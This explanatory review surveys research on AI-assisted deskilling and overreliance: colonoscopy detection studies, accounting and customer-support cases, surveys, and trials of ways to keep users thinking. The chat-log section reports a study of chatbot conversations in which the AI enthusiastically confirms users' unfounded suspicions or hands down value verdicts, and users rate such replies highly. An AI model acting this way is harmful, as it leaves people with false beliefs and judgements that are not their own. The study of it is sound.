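Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with low rates had less room to get worse, but they also mention regression to the mean. A centre that does unusually well for three months has probably had some luck, and its results are likely to fall back towards normal with or without AI. Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be about 4.5 points and could be due to chance. Dropping the centre with the largest change is an unfair test on its own, and detection fell at all four centres, but the exclusion shows how much the overall result depends on Centre 3.

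### What else changed that winter

AI was used on randomly chosen days in the trial, so examinations with and without AI in the same months are broadly comparable. Comparing the months before with the months after lacks this randomization, so any change between autumn and winter could look like an effect of AI.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for bowel cancer on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time.

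Data on how long each doctor spent looking would help to test this, but Budzyń and colleagues had none. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers this an important gap, because a doctor who withdraws the camera faster is likely to find less. Zhou also notes that the doctors' overall rate without AI, 25.7%, was well below the current American target of 35%. The result might not apply to doctors who start with a higher rate.

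The patients may also have changed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, but the result hardly changed, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower in the second period. However, this adjustment doesn't distinguish a patient of 61 from one of 85, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. If the patients who came off the waiting list were less urgent cases, they may have had fewer adenomas for doctors to find.

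The results from days with AI don't show whether doctors had become worse at searching. In the winter, doctors using AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a higher rate than without AI in the same months but a lower rate than without AI in the autumn. After adjustment, the difference between the autumn and the winter days with AI could be due to chance. Detection could also have been lower on all winter days because patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had become worse at searching and AI made up for part of the loss. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need similar centres that never introduced AI, and the study had none.

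Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that randomized trials of these systems could exaggerate the benefit of AI. The same doctors often work both with and without AI in these trials, and if using it makes them worse on the days without it, the trial compares AI with an artificially poor standard. Zhou describes a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. This effect could explain some of that gap, but Zhou objects that nobody can say how much without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

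### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for someone with decades of practice to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This is closer to the unwillingness to try that might explain part of the results in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments than to forgetting what an adenoma looks like. A doctor who had only stopped searching carefully might recover as soon as someone pointed out the problem, without the retraining that a lost skill would require.

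Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. In a letter to the journal, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching for growths themselves. The shorter eye movements occurred while the AI was on, so they would explain worse results on days without AI only if the doctors carried the habit over.

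van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, another letter under the same title as the study, offer a less worrying interpretation. They call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give their attention to others. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame for growths and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmful only where hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The study contains no measure of what the doctors did with any attention they saved, so this is also a hypothesis. And on the days without AI, there was no tool to do the part they had stopped practising.

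Levartovsky and Kopylov also point out that the study left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and sometimes become cancerous. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any loss might be larger for these lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as designed to generate hypotheses, and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

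Much of the coverage has been less careful. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) uses the study as evidence of how quickly AI can erode human abilities, though it also quotes Mori's call for more research. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill through AI and found only this study.

### Later evidence from Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on the closest thing to a replication. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

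| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its starting results. The inexperienced doctors saw older patients in the last phase, and after adjustment their apparent lasting improvement, to 36.3%, almost disappears.

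For experienced doctors, this is fairly strong evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. If their odds of finding a growth had fallen by the same proportion as in Poland, their detection rate would have dropped from 28.3% to about 21%. It was 27.2%, and the study's margin of error excludes a fall that large. A smaller fall, to about 23%, is still possible. Both results could be right if the true effect is smaller than the Polish study reported.

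Both findings could also be right, because they measure different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their final set of colonoscopies an average of about four months after the set with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may cause a drop in performance that fades once people stop using it. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI, but most hospitals that buy an AI system intend to keep it, and their doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors on any day the system fails.

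The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. The experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case they would have had no reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and they might be expected to improve with practice in that time. Without a comparison group that never had AI, it is unclear whether they improved as much as they should have. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. In addition, doctors judged the size of each growth by eye, whereas the Polish centres counted adenomas.

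*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-year study at a single centre in Japan that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and the same number examined without it, matched to be as similar as possible. Doctors' detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors who started with high rates improved. Like the Polish doctors, these doctors were using AI in the other rooms throughout, so this study is a better comparison with the Polish one than the Norwegian study is. But Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss from AI.

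The Japanese results also led to a dispute about whether AI was helping patients. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers are small, 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. Growths that size are hard to overlook, so they think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching didn't account for. This is plausible, but it weakens their own study, because groups that differed in how many cancers they had might also have differed in how many adenomas they had.

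Evidence about trainees is more limited. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors did better on measures of quality in their later work, but the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

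AI can help doctors find more while it is on, and none of these studies contradicts that. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, 42 of which used AI and 97 of which did not. Detection rose with AI whatever the doctor's skill. A hospital that uses AI every day might accept some loss of unaided skill in return, provided that the system seldom fails and the extra growths it finds matter.

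### Accountants who lost their software

A longer and more severe case comes from accounting, though the software wasn't AI. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a firm whose accountants had relied on an automated system. They had used it for more than a decade, according to Scientific American, which describes a 2018 account of the case. When the firm removed the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI* makes the stronger claim that they could no longer perform core accounting tasks.

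Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how the accountants lost their skill. As they came to rely on the system, they paid less attention to what it was doing, made less effort to keep up their own knowledge, and examined its output less carefully. These habits reinforced each other, because people who no longer understand a calculation can't check it well, and if they don't check it, they have little reason to keep understanding it. The accountants and their managers both became complacent, and while the system worked, neither had to notice that anyone had lost a skill.

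This case study of one firm can show how a loss of skill can develop, but not how often it does. It also has no comparison group and no test from before the software arrived. Some staff may never have learned the tasks, which would mean the firm had failed to train newcomers as well as letting old skills decay. Over ten years or more, people also leave and take what they know with them. Whatever the cause, the firm had nobody who could do the work.

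The case suggests why three-month studies could miss the problem. Accountants who have done a calculation by hand for years will probably remember how to do it after three months without practice, but many will have forgotten after ten years, and the colleagues who could have reminded them may have retired.

### Customer support when the AI goes down

The most encouraging workplace evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during conversations with customers. The researchers compared agents who had it with those still waiting, which removes the effect of anything that changed for the whole company at once. Access to the assistant increased the problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average.

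The least experienced and least skilled agents gained most, in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but their quality declined slightly. That decline fits experiments with wrong advice, where people who do well alone have less to gain from an AI and can lose more correct answers by following it.

When the system broke down, the researchers could see how agents worked without it. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, agents were still more productive during these outages than before they started using the AI. Those who had used it more and followed its suggestions more closely kept the largest gains. If following the AI closely had stopped people from learning, these agents should have kept the smallest gains.

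The agents may have learned because the AI showed them what good agents do. Wladawsky-Berger reports that less skilled agents began to communicate more like highly skilled ones. The published version of *Generative AI at Work* (2025) adds that the AI helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents would otherwise see too rarely to learn from. Agents also had to read each suggestion before using it, whereas the accountants could accept their software's result without seeing how it was calculated.

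That contrast is a guess, since the two workplaces differed in almost every respect. The lasting gain may also be smaller than it looks. Agents normally improve during their first months in a job, so some who beat their old results while the AI was down would have done so without ever using it. Those who chose to follow the suggestions closely may have been more eager to learn. The comparison is with agents' own earlier results, so it can't rule out that they would have improved more by working out their own replies. The most skilled agents, who had little to learn from the AI, are most like the Polish doctors, and an average over all agents may hide what happened to this group.

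### Signs of deference in chat logs

Workplace records usually show the result of someone's work, while chat logs also show some of what the person asked and how they reacted to the answer. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They searched for what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes to believe something false, makes a value judgment that is not really their own, or acts against their own values.

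Another Claude model read the conversations and rated each one for its potential to cause each kind of harm, from none to severe. A conversation could distort someone's view of reality if Claude enthusiastically confirms their unfounded suspicion. It could distort their value judgments if they ask whether their partner is a bad person and Claude simply delivers a verdict. It could distort their actions if Claude writes an entire message to the partner and they plan to send it word for word.

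| Kind of harm | Conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that are not one's own | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that conflict with one's values | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, at roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. A popular service would still have many severe cases, since about 770 in every million conversations would have severe potential to leave someone with false beliefs.

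These numbers describe the potential for harm in a conversation, not how often someone was harmed. Most logs end before anyone could tell. A person may ask Claude for a verdict on their partner and then disregard it, or may send a message Claude wrote because it expresses exactly what they meant. The researchers found some conversations in which people had apparently acted on the AI's advice, including some who later regretted sending messages that did not sound like them.

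Users can give Claude's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and they gave a higher share of positive ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that people had acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, but stayed high when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. That makes sense, because someone who still holds a false belief doesn't know that the AI misled them. So a company can't rely on users' ratings to discover this kind of failure, and training a chatbot to earn high ratings could make the problem worse. However, only some users rate replies, and they may differ from the rest.

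Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why. People may have become more willing to bring personal problems to a chatbot, or the users who leave ratings may have changed.

The low figures don't measure how often people rely on AI too much. Someone who asks for the dose of a medicine, gets a wrong answer and accepts it has surrendered as completely as anyone in Shaw and Nave's experiments. But the log shows only a short question and a confident reply, not whether the person checked the answer elsewhere. Logs are best at revealing dramatic cases, in which people write about their trust in the AI.

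### What workers and students say about their own thinking

Researchers can use surveys to ask about things the logs don't record, such as whether someone checked an answer, but they then have to trust people's descriptions of their own thinking.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks they had done with it. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically, how much effort different kinds of thinking had taken compared with doing the task without AI, and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. They reported thinking critically on about three-fifths of the tasks, and on most tasks they reported less effort than they would have needed without AI.

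People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to. Workers also said they spent less effort on finding information and producing a first draft, and more on checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

All of this is self-reported. Lee and colleagues did not watch anyone work, mark the results or test what people could do alone. To report how much effort AI saved, people had to compare the task with doing it without AI, which they had not done, and Yu and colleagues' experiment showed how badly people can misjudge what AI saves them. Less effort is not necessarily a bad sign, either. It is sensible to trust an AI to correct the spelling in an email without thinking critically about it. Confidence in the AI may therefore be associated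 with less critical thinking simply because people are confident in it on easy tasks, which need less critical thinking.

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain about how often they used AI tools, how much they left mental tasks to those tools, and how they thought about information. The correlation between using AI and critical thinking, which Bengio and colleagues cite, was −0.68, unusually strong for a questionnaire. Younger participants relied on AI more and scored lower on critical thinking.

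The critical-thinking scores relied largely on people's descriptions of their own habits, such as how often they question the sources of what they read. People who rate themselves modestly might also admit more readily to depending on AI, which alone could create part of the correlation. Gerlich also reports that cognitive offloading explains much of the connection between AI use and critical thinking. This analysis assumes that AI use leads to offloading, which then weakens thinking, but answers collected on a single occasion cannot confirm that order. A dislike of effortful thinking could produce the same correlations.

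An invented example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose 100 people enjoy effortful thinking and average 80 points on a test, and another 100 dislike it and average 60. AI has no effect on anyone's score. If 30 of the first group and 70 of the second become heavy users, then:

heavy users' average = (30 × 80 + 70 × 60) / 100 = 66

light users' average = (70 × 80 + 30 × 60) / 100 = 74

Heavy users score eight points lower, although AI has harmed nobody. Researchers can adjust for a preference like this if they have measured it, but they can never be sure they have measured everything that matters.

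Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 university students in science and technology subjects. Those who trusted generative AI more and used it more routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking in their coursework. These are also self-reports collected at one time, so they can't show whether the AI use came first. A student who finds a course dull may stop trying to understand it and then let AI do the assignments. The researchers did not compare the students' answers with their performance on an exam without AI. In Bastani and colleagues' school experiment, such an exam revealed a loss that the students had not noticed.

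The three surveys don't show that AI caused these differences, because none of them tracked people from before they started using AI or randomly assigned who used it. The experiments on unaided performance are better evidence of cause, though they cover short periods.

People's worries about losing skills are a poor guide to whether they have lost them, for the same reason that their accounts of their thinking are. In an American survey reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The concern is widespread among people who know the work, but their answers do not measure lost skill. A lack of worry would not be reassuring either, because the accountants in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study did not know what they had forgotten until they had to do it.

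## Trials of ways to keep people thinking

If people make worse decisions with AI because they skip reflective thinking, getting them to reflect should improve their decisions. Trials of ways to make people reflect therefore also test this explanation. If people think harder and still miss the AI's mistakes, lack of reflection was probably not the main problem. Alternatively, they may catch more mistakes but reject so much good advice that their decisions are no better overall.

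Payment and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants tell good advice from bad. But few employers can let people know after each decision whether the AI was right, so researchers have mostly tried changing the software.

### Making people pause before they accept advice

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "time-outs" to interrupt quick judgments and prompt analytical thinking. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them with AI advice in an online study of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

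Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a choice, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With the forcing functions, people followed the AI 48% of the time when it was wrong about the ingredient, compared with 64% when they saw its advice immediately. This supports the idea that some of the harm comes from people not stopping to think. But people regained less than half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice, and they did no better over all the meals. The effects of the three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether people need to form their own answer or whether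 any delay is enough.

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also report that the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Their figures only partly support this. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 8% to 29% at identifying the ingredient, and the rest improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%. On the harder test of also choosing the best replacement, only those who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly.

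Making people do more of the work is not always the best way to help them find errors. In two experiments with 264 and 210 people, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave the user to fill in the rest. Participants used AI suggestions to find the shortest path through a network or to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Full explanations may have worked better in these tasks because they made the suggestions easier to check.

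### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before they produce a long piece of work, so people can catch a misunderstanding early. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted Writing* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find its mistakes. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a finished plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error. For example, the plan for tidying up the minutes of a council meeting left out an essential step.

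One group only had to click "Proceed". A second group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a third had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a fourth answered both questions. Participants then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether they had noticed the error.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it caught significantly more errors than people who answered the "what if" question. But in this comparison they did not do significantly better than people who only clicked "Proceed", so the assumptions question may look effective only because the "what if" question worked poorly.

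The results of the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, contradict the simple averages. In the model, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions question than with no question. The model also gives higher accuracy on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, the opposite of the raw figures. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones, which would mean that the assumptions question improved the odds of accurate feedback. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against asking questions about a plan.

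Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly improve their accuracy, so their opinions can't replace measurements of accuracy. In separate interviews with 12 people, some said the questions helped them structure their checking, while one called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful".

### Thinking first or asking first

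People can also do some of the work before they turn to AI. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested when people should start using AI during a task. The study asked 393 Americans to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had contaminated the city's water offered to help deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to accept or reject the offer and justify their decision in an essay, using seven documents that included a leaked cost estimate, a campaign group's pamphlet and a government brochure on the chemical.

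The researchers randomly gave people either 10 or 30 minutes. Some people had no AI. The others had a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, or all of it. The chatbot was based on GPT-4o and had all the documents.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment about whether a source could be trusted. It lost points for invented claims, repetition and writing errors. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between the numbers of arguments for and against the offer. Participants also summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points.

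| Measure | AI early | AI throughout | AI late | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| One-sidedness, 10 minutes | 3.13 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.49 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Memory, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Memory, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

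With only ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who got it near the end. Those with early access also scored higher than people without AI, but that difference could be due to chance. With 30 minutes the order reversed, and people who began on their own scored about a point higher. Zhi and colleagues describe this as AI impairing performance when there is enough time. The essay scores are weaker evidence than that description suggests, because no two groups with 30 minutes differed significantly. There is good evidence, however, that the effect of having AI depended on how much time people had.

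The results for memory are clearer. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less of the documents than those without it. They were also worse at judging which sources to trust (34% correct versus 44%), though they understood the facts about equally well.

Records of what people did suggest why extra time helped them so little. Those with 30 minutes and constant access to the chatbot opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without AI. The chatbot gave them an average of 6.7 valid arguments, but their essays contained 4.4. They used only some of the material available to them, as one would expect if a ready-made answer discourages further thought. They may also have felt that they had finished. Participants had to stay until the time ran out, while people at work can stop as soon as a draft looks good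 enough.

Late access to the chatbot also led some people to consider a view they had missed. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot for the last ten minutes wrote as many arguments as those without AI, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Of the 48 people with late access, 15 made their essays more balanced after the chatbot became available. One had written only about the dangers of the chemical, then asked the chatbot whether to accept the offer and added that the offer would bring the city immediate financial relief.

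The scores measure how broadly people argued, not whether they made the right decision, because the task had no agreed right answer. A language model counted the arguments, though a researcher who marked the essays of a sample of 100 participants mostly agreed with its counts. The results suggest that asylum officials could benefit from reading the transcript first, then using the summary to look for anything they missed. But reading in that order loses much of the time the summary was supposed to save. Among people given ten minutes, those who got the chatbot late had the lowest essay scores of any group, and 38% of them made little or no use of it.

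### Planning before the AI writes

Designers can also build some early thinking into the tool. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. Each of 297 people wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working. The metacognitive scaffold, meaning a support for thinking about one's own thinking, was a set of panels that made people plan. Before the AI wrote a draft, they had to say who would read the brief, what it should achieve and how much it should cover. They then chose from suggested structures and points to address.

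Half the participants had the panels for their first brief. Nobody had them for the second, but everyone still had the AI.

| Result | Panels on first brief | No panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Remembered topic of first brief after three days | 65% | 46% |
| Remembered topic of second brief after three days | 54% | 38% |

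People who used the panels wrote slightly better first briefs (Hedges' g = 0.29). Their second briefs, written without the panels, were also slightly better (g = 0.21), and they gave the AI clearer instructions the second time. But while using the panels, they found the AI less helpful, felt less in control and reported more mental effort.

GPT-5.4 marked the briefs, and the gain on the first was only 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Human markers read a fifth of the briefs and found a gain of 0.44 points. Their judgment is reassuring, but they saw the original formatting, and the extra headings in briefs written with the panels may have impressed them. Kewenig and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, had not registered their analysis in advance.

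The memory result is less certain because only about half the participants returned for the test. The test was very easy, since people received credit for naming the topic of either brief, but many still failed, which suggests that some had paid little attention. Although the best briefs could win a £20 bonus, 40% of participants pasted much of the task's wording into the chatbot as their instructions for the second brief. Among those who had used the panels earlier, 37% did so.

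The second brief shows whether people learned to use AI better, not whether they could write better without it. The experiment also can't separate the value of planning from that of spending 11 more minutes on a brief. The researchers found the same advantage after adjusting for time, but the panels made people take longer, so the adjustment doesn't show what the other group would have done with the extra minutes.

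### Telling learners how much help they ask for

In the school experiment in Turkey, a tutor that gave hints instead of answers prevented the loss that students suffered with a plain chatbot. But withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and anyone can get the answer from another chatbot. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left the answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them.

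In a preregistered trial, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. During practice, most had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request. Some received brief feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice, with a suggestion of something to notice about their own understanding. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

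| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Across the groups with and without points, feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51). People with feedback scored about five percentage points higher on the test. These results are promising but not firm. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction and so require less evidence. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.22 to 1.00 for asking and 0.98 to 2.33 for the test, so both just include 1, which would mean no effect.

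People who could earn points used the assistant less, but they did not ask for significantly fewer full answers or do any better on the test. Maier and colleagues suggest that the points discouraged all use of the assistant, including for useful guidance. Larger or real rewards might work differently.

Feedback hardly changed how many people asked for a full answer at least once, but it seems to have stopped some of them from making it a habit. After asking for one full answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. Feedback did not make people better at predicting their test scores, so they may not have understood their own abilities any better. They may have asked less simply because they knew the software was keeping track. The forcing functions in the meal experiment mainly helped people who enjoy effortful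 thinking, but there was no sign that this was true of feedback.

People who practised with AI and feedback did about as well on the test as those who practised without AI. The feedback may have prevented harm from using AI, but it produced no gain over practising without it. That harm is uncertain, because people who practised with AI alone scored only three points lower than those without AI, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment did not test people before they practised, so despite the paper's title, it measured how well they learned or refreshed a skill, not whether they lost one.

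### How the assistant behaves by default

In that experiment, only 39% of people with the unmodified assistant ever asked it for a full answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, where answers were easier to get, most of the AI users surveyed had mainly asked for answers. The experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that what an assistant offers first may matter as much as anything added to it.

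Developers have begun to write rules about reliance on AI. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills should get help with learning. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to be open about uncertainty and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Emotional reliance is a different problem from accepting a wrong answer, though being open about uncertainty is relevant to both.

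A rule like Anthropic's is sensible but hard to apply, because it is rarely clear from a short request whether someone wants to learn. It also relies on people knowing what is good for them, but the Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less.

There is little evidence on whether models follow such rules. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon et al., 2025) tested chatbots on behaviour such as encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support for users' agency, with Claude models doing best overall. Those tests predate Anthropic's 2026 constitution and today's models. They also used simulated users and an AI judge, so they don't show whether the chatbots' replies led anyone to think more carefully.

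Companies also offer learning modes, such as ChatGPT's study mode, that ask guiding questions instead of simply answering. But people have to turn these modes on, and those who most want a quick answer are the least likely to do so.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those that help authorities assess asylum claims. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

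Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as asylum and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Making people aware of automation bias may not achieve much on its own, since teaching students about it helped only a little in Skitka's flight experiment. A company could therefore warn its users as the law requires, and they could still miss most of the system's mistakes. Being able to override a system also helps only if the person has the time and the original evidence to judge when to do so.

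### What friction costs

Remedies that slow people down aren't always worth the extra time, even when they work. The panels in the writing experiment added about 11 minutes to a task that otherwise took 16. That delay might be worthwhile for a proposal that affects all of a city's employees, but hardly for a routine email.

Friction can also lower accuracy, because people who are quicker to doubt an AI will sometimes reject good advice. The averages from the meal experiment allow a rough estimate. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, people must have identified the correct ingredient in about 72% of those when they saw its advice at once, and in about 67% when a forcing function came first. The forcing functions therefore gained 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 where it was right. If e is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, they raise accuracy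 when:

19e > 5(1 − e), so e > 5/24, or about 21%

With an AI that is wrong in only 5% of cases, the same forcing functions would lead to about four fewer correct answers per 100. They would still be worth using if catching one of the AI's errors mattered more than five times as much as losing a correct answer, as it might where the AI's rare mistakes are dangerous. This estimate is uncertain, because the 5-point loss could be due to chance and people might respond differently to a more accurate AI. Still, a remedy that looks good in an experiment where the AI is often wrong may do harm with a reliable system.

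People may also abandon systems that demand mental effort. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the researcher Riva says that users of consumer products typically do so even when the effort would improve their decisions. Riva expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to be more willing to make the effort. Participants in these trials were mostly paid volunteers who could not switch the remedy off and used it for a single session. Someone who sees the same question fifty times a day may learn to click through it without thinking.

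Because of these drawbacks, it makes sense to be selective about forcing people to think. Buçinca and colleagues propose doing it only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This requires the software to predict when its advice is doubtful and people to use the warning. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure was not significantly better than giving an explanation alone. In the car-shopping experiment, however, highlighting doubtful figures in red roughly doubled the share of people who chose correctly. Highlighting shows people exactly what to check, whereas an overall confidence score leaves them to find the problem themselves.
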